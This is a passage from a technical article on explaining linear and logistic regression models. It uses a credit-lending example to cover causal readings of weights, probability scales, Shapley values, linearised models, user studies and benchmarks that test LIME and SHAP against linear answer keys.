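The requirement can also exclude real causes. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (2019) discusses a classic example in which half the patients die whether or not they receive a treatment. The death rate is 56% for one sex and 40% for the other, and the sexes receive the treatment at different rates. When the regression includes sex, the treatment is associated with death. If sex is the only thing that affects both treatment and death, this association is a real effect, but the treatment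 still lacks the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues consider such exact cancellations rather irrelevant in practice. Near-cancellations are easier to imagine, for example when doctors give a helpful drug mainly to their sickest patients.

### Adjusted weights as causal effects

Medical papers often print all the coefficients of a regression in their second table, and readers take each one as the causal effect of its feature. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (2026), Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for this mistake in a 2013 article in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. A regression adjusts each coefficient for all the other features in the model, but different causal questions need different adjustments.

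In the lending model, suppose that high utilisation makes people miss payments and that both lead to default. The utilisation weight of 0.04 is for borrowers with the same number of missed payments, so it leaves out any effect utilisation has on default through missed payments. If an extra 50 points of utilisation also caused one more missed payment, the borrower's score would rise by 2.8, whereas the utilisation weight alone gives 2.0. By contrast, a lender that wants to know the effect of a missed payment should hold utilisation fixed, because utilisation affects both missed payments and default.

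Credit history may have the same problem as utilisation. If a longer history leads banks to offer higher limits, it lowers utilisation, and credit history's weight of −0.1 omits that benefit. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) advises against interpreting the coefficients of background variables for this reason. A model that includes them to isolate the effect of another variable also holds fixed something they influence, so their coefficients leave out that part of their effect.

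*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* (2019) describes a related mistake. When a model of health includes several overlapping measures of social position, such as income and education, each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its measure, and none represents what the measures share. Reading the coefficients as a complete set of effects therefore assumes that the shared part has no effect, even though it may be what matters most about social position.

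A single weight can be read causally only under assumptions that the fitted model can't supply. *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) uses the example of chemotherapy and blood clots. Researchers choose one exposure, here chemotherapy, and draw a diagram of how they think the variables affect each other. They then adjust for the common causes of the exposure and the outcome, and leave out anything the exposure affects. The coefficient for chemotherapy can then estimate its total effect, if the diagram is right and no important common cause is missing. The data can contradict some diagrams by showing that variables are related when the diagram implies they should be independent, but the data can't prove a diagram right. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025) adds the assumption that the effect is the same in every group the model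 adjusts for.

A lender that wanted to estimate the total effect of utilisation on default would need a model that includes common causes such as job loss and omits missed payments. It would need another model, one that includes utilisation, to estimate the effect of a missed payment. Either model might predict default less well than the original.

In the medical example, no choice of adjustments would help, because the disease raises the marker, not the other way around. In such cases, Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply recommendations based on a model's output to the real outcome.

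### Comparing weights between models

Leaving a feature out of a logistic regression also usually shrinks the other features' coefficients, even when it is unrelated to those features, whereas the same omission doesn't systematically change the coefficients in an ordinary linear regression. The sociologist Carina Mood warned in 2010 that this shrinkage makes it unsafe to compare logistic coefficients between models, groups or periods.

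Suppose that default depends on utilisation, with a weight of 0.04, and on job loss, which adds 4 to the score. Unlike in the earlier example, job loss is unrelated to utilisation, and half the borrowers at every level of utilisation have lost a job. For simplicity, every borrower uses either 25% or 75% of their limit.

| | Default probability at 25% | Default probability at 75% | Difference in log-odds | Weight per point |
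|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their job | 0.047 | 0.269 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Lost their job | 0.731 | 0.953 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Everyone | 0.389 | 0.611 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

A lender with no record of job losses has only the last row, and its model gives utilisation a weight of 0.018. Each probability in that row is an average of the two above it. Averaging a low and a high probability gives a result closer to one half, where the same difference in probability is a smaller difference in log-odds. The data are not biased, and the weight would shrink in the same way if the lender had assigned utilisation at random in an experiment.

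Both models are correct, and both give exact contributions. For a borrower at 75%, utilisation contributes 3.0 in the model that includes job loss and 1.35 in the other, measured from zero. But someone who compared two lenders' weights could conclude that card debt is more than twice as dangerous for one lender's customers, when the only difference is what the lenders record. Similarly, an analyst who added job loss to the smaller model would see the utilisation weight more than double, even though job loss and utilisation are unrelated. In a linear regression, such an increase would suggest that job loss had been masking part of the effect of utilisation.

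Comparing weights between two models, or between two groups of borrowers, requires assuming that the omitted factors cause the same amount of variation in risk in both. The data usually can't confirm this because they don't include those factors. Changes in probability are safer to compare. In the table, moving from 25% to 75% utilisation raises the probability of default by 22 percentage points on average, whether or not the model includes job loss.

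## From score to probability and from full list to short list

Applicants and lenders usually think of risk as a probability, and few want to read forty contributions. Explanations therefore tend to convert the score into a probability and list only the largest contributions. The proof that the contributions add up to the score doesn't cover either step.

### Where additivity ends

Removing our applicant's two missed payments lowers the score by 1.6, from 0.9 to −0.7, and the probability of default from 0.71 to 0.33. For an applicant with a score of 3.0, the same change also lowers the score by 1.6, but the probability only falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The sigmoid curve is steepest at a probability of one half and flattens towards 0 and 1. For small changes,

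change in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × change in score

where p is the current probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for our applicant and 0.05 for the riskier one.

The curve also makes each feature's effect on the probability depend on the other features. Measured from the average applicant, who has a score of −2.6 and a probability of 0.07, our applicant's missed payments contribute 1.2 to the score. If the lender starts with the average applicant and switches to our applicant's values one feature at a time, changing missed payments raises the probability by 0.13 when it comes first and by 0.29 when it comes last. Utilisation alone raises the probability by 0.20, but utilisation and missed payments together raise it by 0.48, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.33). Because the features interact in the probability, though not in the score, no list of contributions to the probability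 can pass the removal test.

Odds avoid this problem because their factors multiply exactly. Compared with the average applicant, our applicant's utilisation multiplies the odds of default by 5.0, missed payments by 3.3 and credit history by 2.0, in any order. But readers can easily mistake odds for probabilities. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, says at one point that a feature changes the probability multiplicatively, although its formulas correctly apply the factor to the odds. The mistake matters little when the event is rare. If missed payments change first, the probability nearly triples, from 0.07 to 0.20. If they change last, it less than doubles, from 0.43 to 0.71.

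### Ways to divide a probability

Our applicant's probability is 0.64 higher than the average applicant's. A lender that wants to divide this difference among the features has to choose a rule:

| Rule | Utilisation | Missed payments | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change features in the order listed | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Change them in the reverse order | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
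| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Divide in proportion to the log-odds contributions | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Reset each feature alone to its average | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Missed payments are the main reason under the first rule, while utilisation is the main reason under the others. Resetting one feature at a time clearly shows how much each one changes the probability, but these changes add up to more than the total difference in probability.

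Integrated Gradients gives the proportional rule for a logistic regression's probability. Along the straight path from the average applicant to ours, each feature's share of the change in score stays the same, so its share of the change in probability does too. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value both correspond to cost-sharing rules. They give almost the same result here but satisfy different axioms. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) lists proportionality as a property of Integrated Gradients. The baseline Shapley value instead has "demand monotonicity", meaning that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the feature's contribution either.

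An applicant with average utilisation, 32 years of credit history and ten missed payments has a probability 0.88 above average. The proportional rule splits this into 1.20 for missed payments and −0.32 for credit history, although no probability can change by more than 1. With fifteen missed payments instead of ten, their contribution falls to 1.12 under the proportional rule, but their baseline Shapley value rises from 0.93 to 0.96, which is easier to defend to a borrower.

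Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that people justify Shapley values by citing a proof of their uniqueness, even though different ways of applying them give very different results. One source of these differences is which model output is explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for a logistic regression's log-odds, its probability and the decision to accept or refuse. They found that the three could differ on which feature was most important and even on whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

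The lending example has a similar disagreement. With the cutoff of −1.6, changing either the average applicant's utilisation or their missed payments to our applicant's value is enough alone for a refusal. Changing credit history never turns an acceptance into a refusal, whatever the order of the changes. The Shapley values for the decision are therefore 0.5 for utilisation, 0.5 for missed payments and 0 for credit history, even though credit history contributes 0.7 to the log-odds.

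Using probabilities also complicates the choice of reference point. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. Suppose applicants differ only in utilisation, with half at 0% and half at 60%. Their default probabilities are 0.02 and 0.20, which average 0.11. An applicant at 30%, the average utilisation, would have a probability of 0.07. Their utilisation contributes −0.04 relative to the average probability, but nothing relative to the average log-odds. Kumar and Chandran found the same effect for normally distributed features.

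Software uses both scales. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* reports contributions in log-odds. *Explain Prediction*, a documentation page for the data-analysis program Orange, describes contributions as effects on the probability, measured from the average probability in the data. A contribution of 0.3 could therefore mean a rise of 30 percentage points or a much smaller one, depending on the program.

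### The cost of exact values

Each contribution to the log-odds takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Exact Shapley values for the probability can be far harder to compute. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing them exactly is #P-hard for logistic regression, even if the features are independent. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

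They first show that, with independent features, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The average of a linear score is easy to compute because it equals the score at the average feature values. This shortcut doesn't work for the probability, which is a curved function of the score. They prove that a fast way to average the probability would also give a fast way to count the ways a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals.

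The result is about the worst case as the number of features grows. The lending table needed only eight runs of the model, but a lender with hundreds of features would generally have to approximate the Shapley values of the probability, and so lose one of the advantages of a linear model.

Explaining the log-odds avoids these problems for logistic regression, but it doesn't solve them in general. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied language models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. These models are often nearly certain, which hides the effect of removing a word. In one illustration, the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943.

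Delaunay thought computing SHAP values in log-odds might help, but found no consistent benefit on natural text. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, the log-odds version was better at detecting planted rules in which either of two cues was enough, but worse when both were necessary. This isn't surprising, because a language model's log-odds need not be a sum of separate word effects. Log-odds are the right scale for logistic regression because its formula is additive on that scale.

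### Alice, Bob and the linearised model

Dervovic and colleagues argue that the curve makes a logistic regression's weights misleading as explanations. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with predicted risks of 0.10 and 0.25, where 0.5 or more counts as high. Both learn that a feature has a weight of 1.61 and want to know what happens if it rises by one unit.

A weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556, so her risk rises from 0.1 to 0.357. Bob's risk rises from 0.25 to 0.625, so he becomes high-risk and she doesn't. Neither could work this out from the weight without converting probabilities to odds and back.

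The researchers' remedy is to replace the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

linearised probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

They prove that this is the best three-piece linear approximation to the sigmoid in squared error. The lender can apply it to a finished model without retraining. Dividing a weight by 5.2 then gives the change in probability for one unit of the feature. In the example, that change is 0.31 for both people, and the researchers add it to the original risks to get 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. Strictly, the linearised model also changes the starting points, to 0.08 and 0.29, so its probabilities are 0.39 for Alice and 0.60 for Bob, which still makes only Bob high-risk.

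For our lending applicant, the linearised model gives a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.71. Measured from the average applicant, utilisation contributes 0.31, missed payments 0.23 and credit history 0.13. These contributions add up exactly, without an averaging rule.

The researchers tested linearised models on public credit and bankruptcy data using the AUROC, also used in the suppressor benchmark, which measures how well a model ranks risky cases above safe ones. Linearising lowered the AUROC by 0.003 for two flexible additive models and did not measurably change it for a logistic regression with non-negative weights. The gap between predicted and observed rates grew by about 0.005 on average, and the largest gap by about 0.03.

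But any probability below 0.07 becomes 0, and any above 0.93 becomes 1. This is a serious problem for a lender, since most borrowers repay. The average applicant in our example has a probability just below 0.07, so the linearised model would put their probability of default at 0. For two of the linearised models, about 80% of the predictions on LendingClub data were 0 or 1. Dervovic and colleagues accept that their method may not suit users who care about differences among extreme risks.

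The limits also bring back the problem that the straight line was meant to solve. For the applicant with a score of 3.0, the linearised probability is 1. Removing two missed payments lowers it to 0.77, a fall of 0.23 instead of the 0.31 calculated from the weights. The lender would also have to raise its cutoff, because a score of −1.6 corresponds to 17% under the original model and 19% under the linearised one. If it kept the cutoff at 17%, it would refuse some people it now accepts.

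### The JPMorgan study

Dervovic and colleagues sent their survey to 101 people at JPMorgan to find out which version people understand better. Of the 46 who replied, 36 completed the training examples and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

Each of six questions showed a logistic regression's weights beside those of its linearised version, without naming either model. Participants saw an input, both models' outputs for it, and a changed input. They predicted whether each output would rise or fall, and whether it would move by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

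Participants did better with the linearised model on both tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 0.03 to 0.16 for direction and 0.23 to 0.50 for size. The small gap on direction makes sense because the sign of the weight gives the answer in either model. Yet most participants said neither model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the linearised version and one preferred the logistic regression.

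The study tested volunteers from one firm on models with two features. Its results partly reflect how easily people can guess a formula from examples, and a straight line is easier to guess than a curve. The study shows that a logistic regression's weights, without the formula, are a poor guide to the size of changes in probability, even for experts, but not how well the same people would do with the formula and a calculator.

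A lender could also keep the model unchanged and convert the score to a probability for the applicant. It can run the model with no missed payments and report that the probability would be 0.33. This answer is exact, needs no rule for dividing the probability, and doesn't round small risks to zero. But each new question needs a new run.

### What a short list leaves out

Suppose the lender expands its model to forty features. Three applicants have the same three largest contributions, +0.8, +0.7 and +0.6, measured from the average applicant. Each of the other 37 features contributes either +0.1 or −0.1.

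| | First applicant | Second applicant | Third applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest contributions | +2.1 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Other features that raise the score | +3.7 | 0 | +1.9 |
| Other features that lower the score | 0 | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Score, starting from −2.6 | 3.2 | −4.2 | −0.4 |
| Default probability | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A list of the top three contributions would be identical for all three applicants, and every number on it would be correct. But for the first applicant, it would leave out most of the reason for the high score. For the second, it would contain only evidence for default, even though the model gives default a very low probability.

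Because the log-odds contributions add up, the lender can summarise everything it leaves out in a single line. That line would show +3.7 for the first applicant and −3.7 for the second, which distinguishes the two. For the third it would show +0.1, which suggests that the omitted features hardly matter, although they contain a lot of evidence on both sides. Two lines, one for the omitted features that raise the score and one for those that lower it, avoid this problem. If the lender also included the reference point's score, a reader could check the total.

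The lender might instead report how much of the evidence the list covers. When signs are ignored, the top three features account for 2.1 out of 5.8, or 36%, for each of these applicants. This percentage is a useful sign that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the remaining features together raise or lower the score.

A display can also leave out contributions regardless of their size. Explanations of text often highlight words, but a word that isn't in the text can't be highlighted. SHAP's documentation notes that in film reviews, absent words sometimes matter as much as those present. If the word "worst" has a weight of −2 and an average value of 0.2, its absence from a review contributes −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4.

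Some short lists are one-sided by design. A credit denial notice gives reasons for refusal, so it need not mention what counted in the applicant's favour. Someone who reads such a list as an account of the whole score will be misled.

### Whether visible weights help people catch errors

Even a complete list may not help people judge a prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, which predicts a price directly, without a sigmoid.

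The simpler version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The other version used eight features. All participants saw each apartment's features, but only some saw the model's weights. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so differences between groups came from how the model was presented.

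In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

Seeing the simple model's weights didn't make people follow it more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they reported slightly more confidence in it. On typical apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

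The last apartment tested whether participants would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million, including $1.05 million for the bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than those with a black box did. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

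The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted earlier participants from the odd combination of rooms. They also considered that people who could predict the model's high price well might have anchored on it.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction. The harm returned, so anchoring on those guesses can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and among them the researchers found no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. This supports the distraction theory, although the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

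The weights helped the researchers, who used the large weight on bathrooms to design the trap. They had time to study the model and were looking for ways to make it fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimates first, and hiding the weights until they ask to see them.

These experiments involved laypeople, one kind of model and one task, but one result matches the JPMorgan study. In both studies, people could predict a two-feature model without a curve fairly well. The JPMorgan participants did so even without seeing its formula, and mostly failed only when they had to judge how much the logistic regression's output changed. The missing formula was therefore a problem mainly when people had to work out a curve, although neither study tested people who had the formula for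 a curve.

### Contributions in words

Most applicants will get sentences instead of a table. Turning contributions into sentences can introduce errors that weren't in the numbers:

| Sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Compared with an average applicant's, your payment record added 1.2 to your log-odds of default." | Exact |
| "Your payment record raised your risk by 29 percentage points." | Only if the other features already have this applicant's values |
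| "Your payment record more than tripled your risk." | True of the odds, not of the probability when this feature changes last |
| "With no missed payments, the model would put your risk at 33% instead of 71%." | Exact |

The first sentence is accurate but means little to most people. The last is accurate and easy to understand, as long as readers don't take it as a prediction of what would happen in the world. A good restatement also needs features that people recognise, so Lipton's objection to heavily engineered features applies here.

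A lender might ask a language model to write these sentences. Delaunay notes that earlier audits often found language models' explanations of their own answers plausible but unfaithful to the computation behind them. Restating a finished list is easier to check, because software can compare each number and sign with the list. This check only works if each sentence includes its unit and reference point, and a sentence like "Your payment record was a major factor" gives the software almost nothing to compare.

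### Failures of the explanation and failures of reading

Even a reader who never makes a mistake couldn't tell a 96% risk from a 1% risk given only the top three contributions of the forty-feature model. If they were given a division of the probability without the rule behind it, they couldn't work out what would happen if one feature changed. Both failures therefore lie in the explanation rather than the reader, and the lender can fix them by reporting the remainder and naming the rule.

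The same reader would have noticed that the model added $1.05 million for bathrooms to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. The screen showed all the weights and features, so that failure was in how people read the explanation, and a more faithful one wouldn't have prevented it. The warning did help, although it added no information about how the model worked.

The JPMorgan result reflects both the readers' limits and missing information. A perfect reader could have worked out the curve from the examples, but the researchers deliberately left out the formula, which would have made that unnecessary.

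## Linear models as the answer key for other explanation methods

Researchers also use linear models to test other explanation methods. People run LIME and SHAP on models they can't interpret directly, so they normally have no correct explanation to compare the output with. The correct contributions for a logistic regression seem to be known, so a researcher can treat it as a black box, run LIME or SHAP on it, and compare the output with those contributions. An invented data set in which only certain features matter doesn't provide the same check, because a model trained on it may rely on other, correlated features.

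### Two keys that contradict each other

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six explanation methods for tabular data. For logistic regressions, it uses the fitted weights as the answer key. It compares each method's ordering of the features with the key's by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for the reverse. On home-equity loan data, LIME averaged 0.95 and SHAP 0.29. On Adult, a census data set used to predict income, LIME averaged 0.88 and SHAP 0.32.

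SHAP did badly because it doesn't estimate weights. The original lending model's weights rank missed payments first, then credit history, then utilisation. Our applicant's contributions, measured from zero, rank utilisation first, then missed payments, then credit history. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.5, so the exact contributions from the lending table would fail this test.

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, object to using the weights as the answer key because they are the same for every case, while LIME and SHAP explain one case at a time. Their key is weight times value. OpenXAI includes a method, Gradient × Input, that ranks a logistic regression's features in exactly this way, and its rank correlation with the weights was 0.29 on the loan data and 0.22 on Adult. Rank correlation is symmetric,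 so an explanation that matched either key perfectly would score this low against the other.

Another OpenXAI test, which needs no answer key, adds a little random noise to the features a method ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability moves. But this test also favours the weights, because noise in a feature moves the model's score by the feature's weight times the noise. On the loan data, the weights scored 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and a random ordering 0.039.

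### Results on 40 data sets

Rahnama and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 20 regression data sets and logistic regressions to 20 classification data sets, after standardising the numerical features and one-hot coding the categories. They also fitted naive Bayes classifiers, whose log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. They gave LIME and SHAP 5,000 samples each per explanation. For the classifiers, they had both methods explain the log-odds instead of the probability, which is the right choice for a test of additive contributions. They ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions and averaged the rank correlation with the answer key over the test cases. In a blog post about the study, Rahnama counts an average above 0.7 as faithful.

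| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 data sets | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression, 20 data sets | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Pima Indians (8 numerical features) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Adult (6 numerical, 8 categorical) | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The last two rows are for logistic regressions. Pima Indians is a set of medical records used to predict diabetes. On Adult, LIME's agreement with the answer key ranged from one extreme to the other, depending on the person. LIME had scored 0.88 on Adult when the weights were the key.

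The researchers concluded that LIME and SHAP can't yet be trusted for high-stakes classification. When they looked for causes, they found that agreement was lower on data sets with more categorical features. For LIME and SHAP, it was higher on data sets with more pairs of highly correlated features, which contradicted earlier studies. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that correlation matters little when a model has no interactions. That fits the algebra for SHAP's interventional values, but it doesn't explain why agreement rose. The reason may be that the data sets with many correlated features are mostly numerical, like the breast cancer data, which have 30 numerical features and no categorical ones.

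They attribute the low agreement on two data sets partly to the fitted models' poor accuracy. This is unconvincing, because weight times value gives a feature's exact contribution to the model's output however inaccurate the model is.

### Why would logistic regression be harder to explain?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. When the output is the log-odds, a logistic regression is a weighted sum, just like a linear regression. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the methods fail because they fit linear approximations to probabilities, or because logistic regression has more complex decision boundaries. Neither reason can account for the failure in an experiment where the function being explained was linear. The mismatch with the answer key in that experiment must come from the data, the answer key itself or the software.

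The results for individual data sets suggest that categorical features lower the scores. LIME averages 0.84 and SHAP 0.68 on the six classification data sets that have only numerical features. On the other 14, both average 0.01.

One likely reason is that the key measures contributions from zero, while SHAP measures them from its background data. The two can agree for a standardised numerical feature, where zero is the average, but for a one-hot column zero means that the person isn't in the category.

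The following calculations are inferences from the formulas, not findings of the study. Suppose 90% of the lender's applicants have a current account, 90% have a landline, and the model gives each feature a weight of −1. One applicant has a landline but no current account.

| | Measured from zero | Measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Landline | −1 | −0.1 |
| Current account | 0 | +0.9 |

The first list puts the landline at the top, and the second puts the account there. Both lists are exact, but their rank correlation is −1. The second is more useful to the applicant because their missing account is what sets them apart from most other people.

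The same thing happens in an example that Rahnama and colleagues use to illustrate their key. They train a logistic regression on the logical AND of two inputs, and both inputs get a weight of 0.422. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the key gives them contributions of 0.422 and 0. If contributions are instead measured from the average of the four possible cases, they are +0.211 and −0.211, so the inputs matter equally.

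A category with many columns lowers agreement even without a reversal. Suppose the lender codes occupation in ten columns. The key gives nine of them exactly zero for every applicant, a nine-way tie. Measured from the average, each of the nine gets a small contribution, because not being a teacher, say, differs from the average applicant's share of being one. If n columns have distinct contributions in one list and t of them tie at zero in the other, the highest possible rank correlation is

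√(1 − (t³ − t) / (n³ − n))

With n = 10 and t = 9, the limit is 0.52. A data set like Adult, with six numerical and eight categorical features, would have 86 columns if each categorical feature had ten categories. At least 72 of them would be zero for every person, and the limit would be 0.64. Exact SHAP values would then miss the 0.7 pass mark even before counting reversals. This assumes that the study ranked the columns separately, as its formula implies, and that SHAP values were measured from the average.

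### The scaler changes the key

If the key measures from zero, changing what zero stands for should change the results. Rahnama and colleagues tried three ways of scaling the numerical features. Standard scaling puts zero at the average, robust scaling at the median, and min-max scaling at the lowest value. The logistic regressions' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points on any data set. With standard, robust and min-max scaling, SHAP's average agreement with the key was 0.21, 0.30 and 0.24, while LIME's was 0.26, 0.19 and 0.17.

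Individual data sets show larger effects. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), reports SHAP's agreement separately for each scaler. Two of the purely numerical data sets are especially informative:

| Scaler | Zero stands for | Pima Indians | Spambase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The average | 0.86 | 0.24 |
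| Robust | The median | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Min-max | The lowest value | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Robust scaling gave the best agreement, which suggests that SHAP's background was each feature's median. If it had been the average, standard scaling should have agreed best. Neither version of the study states the background. Spambase fits this guess well, because most of its features are the frequencies of words that most emails don't contain, so the median and the lowest value are usually both zero, while the average is higher. With a median background, one-hot columns for rare categories would no longer cause trouble, but the reversal for common ones would be complete. The applicant with a landline and no account would get 0 and +1.

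The 2021 version defends its key as the "only" decomposition the model uses to generate the log-odds. That is true of the multiplications the software performs on the scaled features. But two lenders could scale the same feature differently, fit models that give every applicant the same score, and get different keys. Someone studying the model's behaviour therefore needs a key with a stated baseline for each contribution.

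The reference point doesn't explain everything. The study's third method, local permutation importance, replaces one feature's value with the values from other cases and averages the change in the output. For a linear score, this average is

w × (average value − this case's value)

which is the exact SHAP value with the opposite sign, if both use the same cases. Since the study compares absolute sizes, the two methods should have scored the same. On the red wine data they scored 0.14 and 0.88 for the same linear regression. The researchers were surprised that a method they class as non-additive sometimes beat LIME and SHAP, but for a linear score its values do add up. Differences in background data or software must account for at least some of the results.

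The results also differ between the two versions of the study. On the same 20 classification data sets with standard scaling, the 2021 averages for logistic regression were 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP, about twice the later ones. On the *Titanic* passenger data, LIME's agreement fell from 0.78 to −0.02 in the later version. Treating any single figure as a property of LIME or SHAP would therefore be unwise.

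### A key adjusted for each method

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, criticise earlier studies for comparing SHAP values with coefficients. They convert each method's output to the same kind of quantity before comparing. They rescale LIME's coefficients to the original units and multiply them by the feature values. They add each feature's average contribution in the background data back to its SHAP value.

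Their models are additive but mostly not linear, because some terms are curves and others combine two or more features. When an explanation gives separate entries to features that interact in the model, Carmichael and Scheirer add up those entries and compare the total with the model's joint term. They tested five methods on 2,000 artificial formulas and on models trained on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance for LIME and SHAP on the real data. A distance of 0 means the explanation and the answer key have the same proportions, and 1 means they are unrelated.

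| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | Additive neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | Additive neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | Additive neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Additive neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

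The study's results match Rahnama and colleagues' finding that LIME can fail on an additive model, but contradict their finding about SHAP. COMPAS and the loan data are classification tasks, and COMPAS has categorical features, yet SHAP's error was almost zero on both. This supports the view that SHAP's low scores in Rahnama and colleagues' study came largely from the comparison.

Adding back the averages makes the test easier for SHAP, though, because it puts part of the correct answer into the explanation. If SHAP returned zero for every feature of our lending applicant, adding back the average applicant's contributions would give 1.2, 0.4 and −1.2, compared with true contributions of 2.8, 1.6 and −0.5. The cosine distance would be 0.19, about as good as LIME's result for the neural network on the loan data. SHAP's errors on the tabular data are far smaller than that, so the adjustment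 probably isn't the reason they are so small. Subtracting the averages from the answer key instead would avoid the problem.

LIME's errors are also hard to interpret. For example, the curved utilisation term 0.06 × utilisation − 0.0002 × utilisation squared contributes 3.22 at 70%, where its slope is 0.032 per point. If LIME found this slope exactly, the conversion would multiply it by 70 and get 2.24. The test would count 2.24 as an error, although the slope correctly describes the effect of a small change in utilisation.

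On the artificial formulas, every method's errors grew as the researchers added features and interactions. Some methods also returned no explanation for many formulas. LIME explained 39% of the formulas and SHAP 91%, so their averages cover different sets of problems.

### What a pass or a failure shows about non-linear models

Rahnama and colleagues present their test as a sanity check. They accept that a method can pass the test and still fail on a complex model, but argue that a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one. Carmichael and Scheirer reason similarly.

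A pass is weak evidence because a linear score hides the differences between methods. Measured from zero, the Shapley value and Gradient × Input both give our applicant the contributions in the original lending table. Now add the earlier interaction, 0.01 × utilisation × missed payments, which is worth 1.4 for this applicant:

| | Shapley value | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 3.5 | 4.2 |
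| Missed payments | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Years of credit history | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The score is 5.3 above the intercept, so Gradient × Input counts the interaction twice. Both methods would have scored perfectly on the linear model. The test also can't show how to divide a joint effect. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid that question by checking only the total for features that interact, so a method could give the whole 1.4 to either feature and still pass.

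Failing to match the answer key counts against a method only if the method is meant to compute what the key contains. SHAP is not meant to reproduce the weights, so its score of 0.29 against them is not evidence of how it would handle a neural network. But if the method and the key use the same output and reference point, a failure is serious, because the method has got a weighted sum wrong. The cause could be too few samples, a bug, or a setting that drops features. Carmichael and Scheirer turned off such a setting in SHAP because it would have removed too many features. Any of these faults could also affect explanations of a non-linear model.

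Matching the reference point is easy for SHAP. According to RDocumentation's page on the R package kernelshap, its sampling method gives exact contributions for additive models as long as the background is the full training data. With a smaller background, the answer key can use that background's average. Balfaqih and Arief did this when checking their freight model, and SHAP passed even though the features included one-hot columns.
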